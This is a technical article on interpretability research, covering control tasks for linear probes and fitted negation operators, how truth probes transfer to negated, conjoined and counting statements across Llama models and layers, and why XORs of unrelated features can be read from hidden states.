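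The method can fail. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one of their two versions of description length was shorter for the random copy's second layer than for the trained model's (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). For operators, a similar measure would plot the error on new statements against the number of pairs used to fit the map (original proposal). Two maps could reach the same final error but need very different numbers of pairs to get there.

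### Matching the control to the shortcut

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that random labels sometimes measure more than the probe's ability to learn, contrary to what control tasks assume. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, itself output a word's part of speech. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

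| Method | Real labels, trained model (%) | Control labels, trained model (%) | Real labels, random model (%) | Control labels, random model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Low selectivity can mean that the probe is flexible, or that the model's states make words easy to identify. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests it memorizes the most. But on the random model, it did barely better than always choosing the most common label, so its 74% score on the control task must depend partly on the trained model.

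Selectivity can even be negative for a real property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), it was negative at every stage of training for two measures of a word's place in the grammatical structure of a sentence. These measures depend on context, and a linear probe could read word identity from the states more easily. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that random labels for words are also the wrong control for counting characters, because a probe can't derive the count from word identity alone. This argument is convincing only if the test words are new to the probe, since it could otherwise memorize a count for each word (original derivation).

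A control should therefore target the particular shortcut that could produce a high score. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled for a shortcut based on position. They took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and used a probe to predict which states would lead to the correct answer. Earlier states led to the correct answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

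They trained two kinds of control probe. For the first, every state at a given position received the same random label, so the probe had to recover the position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states. Averaged over 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes reached AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real probe. The real probe must therefore detect more than position. But on one task about causal judgements with a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe reached only 0.524, slightly below the first control.

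Other studies from 2026 used similar checks:

- *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave each input the whole sequence of labels from another input. On a parity task, the control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect.
- Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, required a nonlinear probe to beat a control task before counting its success. This rejected six apparent successes on the colours of objects, where the probes had exploited how common each colour was.
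- *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) added a classifier that received only short character sequences from the text. It measures how much of the label is predictable from wording, without any hidden states.

### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50 with random weights, and 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes could not have constructed the distinction themselves. The comparison is convincing for this case, but it covers only one topic and one middle layer.

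Probes on random networks sometimes score better than chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a fully randomized BERT did so when predicting the sentiment of film reviews. The labels may explain why Bao and colleagues' result was different. Single words such as "terrible" often reveal sentiment, and random layers can preserve traces of individual words, whereas the truth of a statement about an animal depends on how its words combine (original derivation).

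A harder baseline keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the layers above them. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on such a network, almost as high as on ELMo's trained second layer. Bao and colleagues also randomized the word vectors, so their control cannot separate the word vectors' contribution from that of the later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests intermediate options, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

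### Why a perfect fit is uninformative

The linear "not" for Llama-3.1-8B described earlier has about 16.8 million weights and can fit up to 4,096 independent pairs exactly, whatever the targets are.

To see why, write the input states as the columns of a matrix H and the targets as the columns of Y. The map N fits every pair exactly if NH = Y. If the input states are linearly independent, there is a matrix L with LH = I. Choosing N = YL then gives

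NH = YLH = Y

The argument places no condition on Y. With states of two numbers, for instance, an analyst could ask for a map that sends (1, 0) to (5, −3) and (1, 1) to (2, 7). These targets are arbitrary, but this matrix produces both:

```
N = |  5  -3 |
    | -3  10 |
```

The error on the fitting pairs would be zero whether the targets were the correct negations, the negations of other statements or random numbers (original derivation).

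The problem fades only gradually above the limit. With n fitting pairs and states of d numbers, least squares can account for about d/n of the squared length of random targets. For d = 4,096, that is half with 8,192 pairs and a tenth with 40,960 (original derivation).

Testing on new statements removes this advantage but creates another difficulty, because a language model's hidden states often point in similar directions. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between GPT-2's states for cities in different countries. If the vectors have similar lengths, their cosine similarity to their average is about 0.94, by the square-root rule from earlier. A map that always returned this average would therefore score about 0.94 on new cities (original derivation).

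Liétard and colleagues also offer a precedent for measuring what a map achieves beyond this. They predicted the coordinates of cities from hidden states, then randomly reassigned the coordinates, refitted the map ten times and computed

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

For cities, a linear map from the larger of the two BERT models had 55.5% less error than the control. But predictions across the tested models were still off by roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, so a map can clearly beat the control and remain imprecise.

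### What beating a control means for "not"

Even a map that never negates anything can greatly reduce the error on negation. Suppose part of each state encodes truth as 1 or −1, equally often. Another part, the marker, is 0 for affirmative sentences and 1 for sentences with "not". The rest encodes the subject matter and has a total variance of 100. A correct "not" reverses the truth part, changes the marker from 0 to 1 and preserves the subject matter. The table shows the average squared error of several maps (original derivation).

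| Map | Truth | Marker | Subject matter | Total | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to shuffled pairs | 1 | 0 | 100 | 101 | 0% |
| Returns the state unchanged | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Adds a constant shift | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96% |
| Correct negation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The shuffled map can at best return the average target, so almost any map that preserves the subject matter beats it easily. Comparing a fitted operator with the strongest simple baseline is more informative. An operator with a total error of 2 would have 98% less error than the shuffled map, but only 50% less than the constant shift.

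A single control is therefore not enough. The set proposed below is original, but parts of it have precedents. Liétard and colleagues shuffled their targets, and Hernandez and colleagues compared their maps with an unchanged state and a constant shift.

| Control | False conclusion it rules out | False conclusion it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs: reassign the targets at random and refit | The map found a relation, when it only had many weights or very similar targets | The relation is negation, when the map only copies the topic |
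| Identity map: return the state for A unchanged | The map negates, when it only preserves content | The map reverses truth, when it only adds a trace of "not" |
| Constant shift: add the average difference | The change depends on the operand, when one fixed change does as well | The part that depends on the operand reverses truth, when it only adjusts for topic or length |
| Inserted word: refit with a meaningless word in place of "not" | The change is specific to negation, when any extra word causes it | The map reverses truth, when it only reproduces features particular to the word "not" |
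| Low-rank map: restrict the change to a few directions | The relation is simple, when only millions of weights can fit it | The simple relation is negation, when it is a surface feature |
| Separate operands: use no statement in both fitting and testing | The map works on new operands, when it only stored results for familiar ones | The map works on any topic or sentence form |

Shuffling targets is a stricter test when the analyst swaps them only among statements with the same topic and a similar length. A map that merely copies the topic will then do no better on the real pairs than on the shuffled ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas's second control uses the same logic, with position in place of topic.

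To control for the effect of inserting a word, the analyst could fit a map on pairs such as "The door is open" and "The door is blick open". The nonsense word should have as many tokens as "not" and occupy the same place in the sentence. Because nonsense may disrupt the model's processing, a second version could use a real word that preserves the truth value, such as "indeed". The analyst should then score each map on the targets for "not". If either does nearly as well as the negation map, most of the negation map's score comes from inserting a word.

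The low-rank map needs some care. A matrix of rank 10 would compress the whole state into 10 dimensions and lose most of the subject matter. A better form is

N = I + UVᵀ

where U and V each have r columns. The identity matrix preserves the state, and the second term changes it in at most r directions. For r = 10, this takes 81,920 weights, about 0.5% of the full matrix, and it can fit arbitrary targets exactly for only 10 independent pairs (original derivation). The form is flexible enough for a correct "not" in simple cases. The matrix N′ described earlier, which swaps two truth vectors and preserves everything perpendicular to them, has r = 1. If the low-rank map fails, however, the network may still represent negation in a more complicated way.

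For "and", it is easy to let the same statements into both the fitting and test sets. One hundred statements form 4,950 unordered pairs. If an analyst puts a random 80% of the pairs in the fitting set, almost every statement in the test pairs will also appear in the fitting set with a different partner. The analyst should divide the statements before pairing them. Using 80 statements for fitting and 20 for testing gives 3,160 fitting pairs and 190 test pairs, and the analyst has to discard the 1,600 pairs that combine a statement from each group. For "not", a statement and its negations should stay on the same side of the split.

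A map fitted for conjunction also needs a check that it uses both operands. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline by comparing two probes. One receives the baseline and the representation, and the other receives the baseline and zeros in place of the representation. Similarly, an analyst could fit one map for "and" to the states for A and B, and another to the state for A and a vector of zeros (original proposal). If both maps do equally well on new pairs, the comparison gives no evidence that the first map uses B.

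The analyst can also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that sufficiently complex maps can make even random networks appear to implement a chosen algorithm. Linear maps are much more restricted, but they may still fit a random network's states well, because adding "not" to a sentence changes those states too, perhaps in a fairly regular way (original derivation). If a fitted "not" came equally close to its targets in the trained and random networks, its accuracy would not be evidence of learned negation. This comparison covers only distances between vectors, because a random network gives no meaningful answers. Checking whether the operator reverses truth requires a trained network and a way to read truth from its states.

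## Transfer tests: truth probes on negated and compound statements

Analysts usually read truth from a language model's states with a probe. In a *transfer test*, they train the probe on affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France", then apply it without further training to negations, conjunctions and disjunctions. The test examines the network's own state for "not A", which is the right-hand side of the matching condition, and uses no fitted operator. That state should encode the truth of "not A" in the same format that the state for A uses to encode the truth of A. If it does, a single *truth direction*, a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, should work for both.

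Negation makes the test severe because it reverses a statement's truth but keeps most of its words. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether a city and a country are associated with each other in text:

| Statement | True? | City and country associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

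The two columns agree on affirmative statements, so affirmative training data can't show which one the probe has learned. They disagree on every negated statement. On a set of negations, a probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks association should have one near 0. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the probe's direction is unrelated to both.

### Below-chance accuracy on negated facts

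Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe, a small neural network that receives the model's internal state at the end of a statement. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about six subjects, such as animals and inventions, then tested them on a seventh, such as scientific facts, and on negations like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For each condition they kept the best of ten probes, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

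| Test set | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts, after some negated training data | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies, after some negated training data | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 0.5. Five of the six probes without negated training data did worse than that. This can't be explained by "not" shifting every score by the same amount, because that would at most make a probe call nearly everything true or nearly everything false, which would pull accuracy down only towards 0.5. An accuracy of 0.373 means that the probe classified false negations as true more often than it did true ones (original derivation).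 A probe that ignored "not" would have been wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, and would have scored 0.17–0.19 on the negated facts. The five probes scored between that level and chance.

For the third row, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. A probe with access to a general representation of truth should have done well after this training. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

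### Scale and depth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the reversal depends on the model's size and on the layer. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and used fixed templates to write simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They recorded the models' internal states at the punctuation mark ending each statement.

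In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and aligned later still. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were also opposite in this model, but they were the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. A feature that represented only whether the first number is larger would produce the opposite directions without any negation (original derivation).

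Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two kinds of feature. One correlates with truth in both sets of statements. The other, such as "close association", correlates with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. Training on both sets should cancel out the second kind, and adding negated city statements to the training data improved average transfer. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes may have learned something specific to "not". But training on "smaller than" as well as "larger than" also helped on other datasets, which have a very different structure.

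Transfer was strong in the two larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words, although the topic and sentence form were new. The probes can't have relied only on how probable the text was. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities but −0.63 for negated cities, because "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth conflict. Truth probes for the same model often transferred well to negated statements, according to a comment on the online post *How well do truth probes generalise*.

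### Two directions for truth

Building on the idea of two features, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate, in models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Along one direction, which is general, true statements lie on the same side whatever their *polarity* (affirmative or negated). Along the other, true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones.

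A simplified version makes it possible to calculate when a probe will fail (original derivation). Write the hidden state as

h = c + τg + τπp

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, g is the general direction, p is the polarity-dependent direction and c is everything else. True and false affirmative statements then separate along g + p, and negated ones along g − p. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses the same relation in reverse, defining the general direction from the sum of the affirmative and negated truth directions and the polarity-dependent one from their difference.

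The product τπ, an exclusive-or of truth and polarity, is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so τπ = 1 × −1 = −1, which is the truth value of "Paris is in Australia". The p part of the state therefore records this value, while the g part records the truth value of the whole statement.

A probe that subtracts the average state of false affirmative statements from the average state of true ones finds a direction proportional to g + p. Applied to the truth-related part of a negated statement's state, it gives

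(g + p) · τ(g − p) = τ(|g|² − |p|²)

because the two cross terms cancel. If g is longer than p, the probe ranks negated statements correctly, though with a smaller margin. If they have the same length, it can only guess. If p is longer, the score has the wrong sign and the probe systematically mistakes true negations for false ones.

To avoid this failure, Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier that takes polarity into account. As described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), the method subtracts the mean state, finds one direction that predicts truth and another that predicts polarity, projects each state onto both, and combines the two projections into a probability. The classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*. On a more realistic set of 52 scenarios in which a model lies, its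 accuracy was 95 ± 2%, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear probe.

A reader of that summary asked online whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of other features that happens to work on the statements tested. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule out a mixture, but that the direction had also worked on new topics, new statement types and different final punctuation. The same doubt applies to any probe that passes a transfer test, since a later test could always reveal another feature that behaves like p.

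### Transfer across eight models

Bao and colleagues suspected that the earlier failures came from the language models, not the probes. Using eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements for each of six topics, then tested the probes on the negations of those statements.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
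| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The trend with capability is clear, but Bao and colleagues used a lenient criterion for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. Even the 0.58 that one of their probes reached with random weights would have passed. If every probe had performed at chance, about three of the six topics would have counted as successes, so four of six is weak evidence of transfer. Six successes or six failures are more informative, because chance would produce each only once in 64 attempts if the topics were independent. The probes for Llama-2-7B, which failed on all six topics, were therefore probably inverted and not just uninformative (original derivation).

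### Inversion in early layers

Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model, but Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. The same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers. Accuracy on affirmative statements alone would therefore give an analyst no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7.

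They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the states each of the two directions explains. If g and p are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to |g|² and |p|², and the probe's margin on negated statements, relative to its margin on affirmative ones, is

(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

| Layer | Share for g | Share for p | Relative margin on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
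| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

The calculation predicts inversion at layer 7, as Poulis and colleagues observed (original derivation). A margin of −0.58 is enough to produce an AUROC near 0 if the probe separates affirmative statements very well. Suppose the average scores for true and false affirmative statements are six standard deviations apart, with normally distributed noise. On negations, the averages would be 3.5 standard deviations apart, with false statements scoring higher, and the AUROC would be about 0.01.

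At layer 12 the prediction is a tie, so small differences between topics should decide whether transfer succeeds. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, where transfer worked on four topics and failed on two.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity, perpendicular directions, and the same g and p for every topic. It also assumes a probe based on average states, whereas Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which adjusts for noise. The two shares add up to only about 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so much of the truth-related variation lies in other directions that could strengthen or weaken the inversion. The predicted sign is therefore more reliable than the predicted size.

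By layer 16, p was declining and g explained more of the variation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This is a convincing criticism of studying a single layer, but it is compatible with the subspace existing at the layers Bürger and colleagues examined. In the terms used above, the early layers mostly record whether the statement without "not" is true, and the later ones whether the whole statement is. This is roughly the transition one would expect if the network applied the negation in between (original derivation).

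### Consequences for a fitted "not"

The same formula shows what a fitted "not" has to do at each layer (original derivation). The state for an affirmative statement A contains τ(g + p), where τ is the truth value of A. The negation has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so its state contains

−τg + τp

A correct negation operator must flip the g part, leave the p part unchanged, and add whatever trace the word "not" leaves. At layer 7, g is short, so even a map that copied the truth-related part unchanged would come close to the target.

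Checking the operator's output with a probe trained on affirmative statements can also mislead the analyst. At layer 7, this probe gives a correct output the score τ(|p|² − |g|²), which has the same sign as the score for A, so the analyst would conclude that nothing had been negated. An incorrect operator that flipped both parts would give −τ(|g|² + |p|²) and appear to negate perfectly. The analyst should instead use a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, for which the p parts cancel and only g remains.

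If a share q of the training statements are negated, a probe based on average states finds the direction g + (1 − 2q)p, so a small share of negated statements barely reduces the weight on p. Levinstein and Herrmann trained on 550 negated statements and roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 3%, which would reduce the weight on p by only about 7%. Their probes were nonlinear and trained to minimize errors, so the few negated examples could have affected them more than this calculation implies, and their accuracy did rise. But the modest improvement is poor evidence that the model lacked a general truth direction.

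### The probe, the layer or the model

Levinstein and Herrmann attribute the failures to the probes. They argue that supervised training tends to pick up accidental correlations, and that more examples of negation would probably improve the probes without removing the general problem. Bao and colleagues reply that, from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe performed about equally well. They argue that if simple probes transfer on one model and fail on another, the inconsistency lies in the model. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failures to the layer being probed.

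The formula supports part of each position. Training on affirmative statements favours g + p over g alone because g + p separates true from false more widely. Bao and colleagues' comparison suggests that a different probe trained on the same data will usually find the same combination. In this sense, the problem comes more from the training data than from the type of probe. Whether g + p leads to inversion depends on the lengths of g and p, which vary by layer and model.

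The effect of the layer is harder to separate from the effect of the model. Llama-2-7B failed at layers 12 and 13 of 32, but it may develop a general truth direction at a later layer than Llama-3.1-8B does, or it may never develop one. Bao and colleagues had some reason to choose those layers, because they looked for where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group. But for Llama-2-7B, this measure had a clear peak for only one topic. Testing transfer at every layer of all eight models would show whether the weaker ones match the stronger ones at later layers.

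Depth alone cannot explain the inversions that Levinstein and Herrmann found in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model. If truth representations changed across its layers as they did in the models that Poulis and colleagues tested, a general direction should have taken over by then. The discrepancy may arise because Levinstein and Herrmann used the state at the last word instead of the final full stop, though they report that this choice made little difference in initial tests. The last layers may also devote more of the state to predicting the next word, which would make truth less prominent there (original suggestion). Neither explanation has direct support, so their result remains evidence that the transition to a general direction does not occur in some models or for some kinds of statement.

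### Conjunctions, disjunctions and counting

Transfer to "and" and "or" looks more successful than transfer to "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. Scores were lower for "or" than for "and" on three topics, and Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

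A probe can do well on these tests without any representation of "and" or "or" (original derivation). Suppose its score is the number of true operands. True conjunctions score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, while true disjunctions score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Within each set, the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC measures only this ranking, so it doesn't reflect the different cutoffs that the two connectives require.

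A probe that detects the truth of only one operand would also do fairly well. Marks and Tegmark made each operand of their conjunctions true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions would be true. On such a dataset, a probe that detected only the truth of the second operand would have an AUROC of 0.79. It would have the same AUROC on their disjunctions, where each operand is true with probability 0.29.

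A stricter test would put both connectives into one dataset and keep only the pairs with one true operand and one false one:

| Statement | True? | True operands |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru | no | 1 |
| Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru | yes | 1 |

A probe that only counts true operands would score 0.5 here. A probe that passed would have to respond to the connective, but it might simply score sentences containing "or" higher. Adding pairs with two true or two false operands and scoring each row of the truth table separately would expose that shortcut.

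Counting statements are a harder case. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". This sentence doesn't contain "and", "or" or "not", but it is equivalent to a long formula built from them, since some pair of cities must be in Germany and the other three must not be (original derivation). With only two cities on the list, "exactly 2" is a conjunction, and probes trained on such sentences were almost perfect on new ones. Their AUROC fell to 0.57 on lists of five cities. Probes trained on the longer lists reached only 0.82.

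Most of the drop in the second figure appeared once the list had three cities, and longer lists made little further difference. Poulis and colleagues take this as a sign that genuine counting is the obstacle. The model may also have failed to work out the answers, which would have left no truth value for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and they note that truth might be encoded nonlinearly or at other positions in the text.

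### Context, task and prompt

Even for simple statements, a truth direction can depend on the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) by placing supporting or contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before the statement being probed. The probes' outputs generally responded to this context, which is reasonable when it bears on the statement, but they often also changed when it should have made no difference. The kind of error varied with the layer, model and data. A probe that passes a transfer test on isolated sentences may therefore still be unreliable in a longer passage.

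Poulis and colleagues changed the instruction instead. They compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with a prompt that asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". For simple, negated and conjoined statements about cities, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost perpendicular. Changing the final colon to a full stop had little effect. A meaningless sentence of the same length ("Green table running bright.") also moved the direction, but by less. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. The word "Answer" may matter because the model's reply comes next, so the state there may encode "yes" or "no" (original suggestion).

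The instruction sometimes made truth directions more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to the simple, negated and conjoined city statements without the instruction, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with it. An operator fitted to the states of bare statements might therefore fail on prompts that ask a question, even if the model represents negation well in both cases. Analysts should fit and test at the same position under the same prompt before treating a failure as evidence about the network.

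Studies disagree about how far truth directions extend across tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that the directions for different tasks had little in common. However, they studied whether a model's own answers are correct, which may involve different information from whether a statement it reads is true. Bao and colleagues found partial transfer between statements and answers. They used a probe trained on simple statements to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the answers were correct. Of those the probe accepted, 64% were correct, which implies that about 20% of those it rejected were correct (original derivation).

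Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. They see this as a hopeful sign that a universal boundary between true and false exists. The improvement may also mean that varied data cancel out many task-specific features, just as adding negated statements cancels out p.

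As a compromise, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that a model contains truth directions at several levels of generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also identifies a subspace with several directions that each help a model distinguish true from false propositions. If a model has both general and topic-specific truth directions, a correct "not" may have to flip several of them together, and an operator fitted on one topic could flip that topic's own direction while leaving the general one unchanged. The operator would then pass tests on new statements about the same topic but fail on a different topic (original derivation).

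## Why reading out a logical combination does not show that the model uses it

In the transfer tests, a probe could rank conjunctions and disjunctions correctly just by counting true operands. A new probe trained to read "A and B" directly from a hidden state can also succeed even if the network has never combined A with B.

### Moving a threshold

Suppose a state records A along one direction and B along another, as numbers a and b that are 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe can add them and compare the sum with a cutoff:

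| A | B | a + b | "A and B" (above 1.5) | "A or B" (above 0.5) | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | false | false | false |
| false | true | 1 | false | true | true |
| true | false | 1 | false | true | true |
| true | true | 2 | true | true | false |

The network's state is the same for both connectives, and only the probe's cutoff changes. The network stores two separate facts, and the probe combines them.

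The last column is *XOR*, or exclusive or. No cutoff works for it, because the sum would have to be high for the two middle rows and low for the other two. Other weights don't help. Like the additive maps discussed earlier, every linear score s satisfies

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

but XOR needs both scores on the left to be below the cutoff and both on the right to be above it (original derivation). A linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75% if they are equally common. A higher score means that the state contains something beyond separate records of A and B, so XOR looks like a stricter test of whether the network has combined them.

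Reading "and" and "or" from a model that computes only a and b also requires the states for each row of the truth table to form tight clusters. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that two features can each be linearly separable while their conjunction and disjunction are not, even after another layer of processing. They therefore use a stricter definition, under which a linear reading must come within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every input. By this definition, "and" can no longer be read from a and b alone, because the best linear reading, ½(a + b) − ¼, is off by ¼ in every row (original derivation).

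### XORs of unrelated features

Rohin Shah had suggested that XORs can often be read out of a language model's representations even when they serve no apparent purpose. In 2024, Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this claim, aiming to prove him wrong.

Marks took 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 states at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the data, and tested them on the other 20%.

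The probes read the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. This is unsurprising for the XOR of "is true" and "contains 'not'", because the polarity-dependent direction in the transfer tests records it. But the probes could also read the XOR of "begins with 'Alice'" and "contains 'not'", which has no natural meaning. They could still do so after Marks split the statements into affirmative and negated groups and subtracted each group's average state, which makes it impossible for a linear probe to detect "not" itself. He got similar results when he put the names at the end, and when he followed randomly generated text with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

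The effect may not be universal. One commenter tested a different, unnamed model on product reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" added. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment scored above 90%, but probes for the XOR of the two reached only 75%, the score a probe would get by detecting "or" instead. The commenter expressed low confidence in this result. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

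Marks also reran his test on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but probes for the XOR of the two scored no higher than 75%. Some probes scored well below 50%, which made commenters suspicious. Marks attributed the low scores to the small dataset, in which a word that happens to be associated with truth in the training part must be associated with falsehood in the test part. He repeated the comparison with 10,000 inputs to check this.

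### Possible sources of a readable XOR

If everything except A and B stays fixed, the state can always be written as

h = c + av + bu + abw

where v is the effect of A alone, u is the effect of B alone, and w is the *interaction*, the extra change when both are true. If w points in a direction that v and u cannot produce between them, a linear probe can extract the product ab. It can then read XOR, because XOR equals a + b − 2ab, and every other connective as well (original derivation). A readable XOR may therefore require only that the effects of A and B don't add up exactly, provided that w is large enough to stand out from other variation in the states.

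Nonlinear layers easily produce interactions between their inputs. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a and b are each 0 or 1, and one neuron computes ReLU(a − b) while another computes ReLU(b − a), their sum is the XOR of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise (original derivation). Neurons with mixed positive and negative weights occur by chance in any large network.

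But if chance were enough, the XOR should also have been readable in Marks's shuffled network. A commenter tested this by passing lists of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers. XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. The commenter noted that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough to make XORs readable this way.

Another commenter suggested that interference between features could produce the interaction. If some attention heads carry information about both A and B, the two features compete for the heads' limited attention, so A is represented slightly differently when B is present. If this difference is systematic, a probe can use it to read out the XOR. On this account, the XOR is a side effect of useful computation, which would explain why it disappears when the weights are shuffled.

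Marks thought probes most likely combine weak signals from many useful features. For example, it is useful for a model to represent "Michael Jordan" separately from "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", and many such features might correlate slightly with the conjunction of two unrelated properties. He still found this somewhat surprising, because it would require either very many such features or unusually clean ones.

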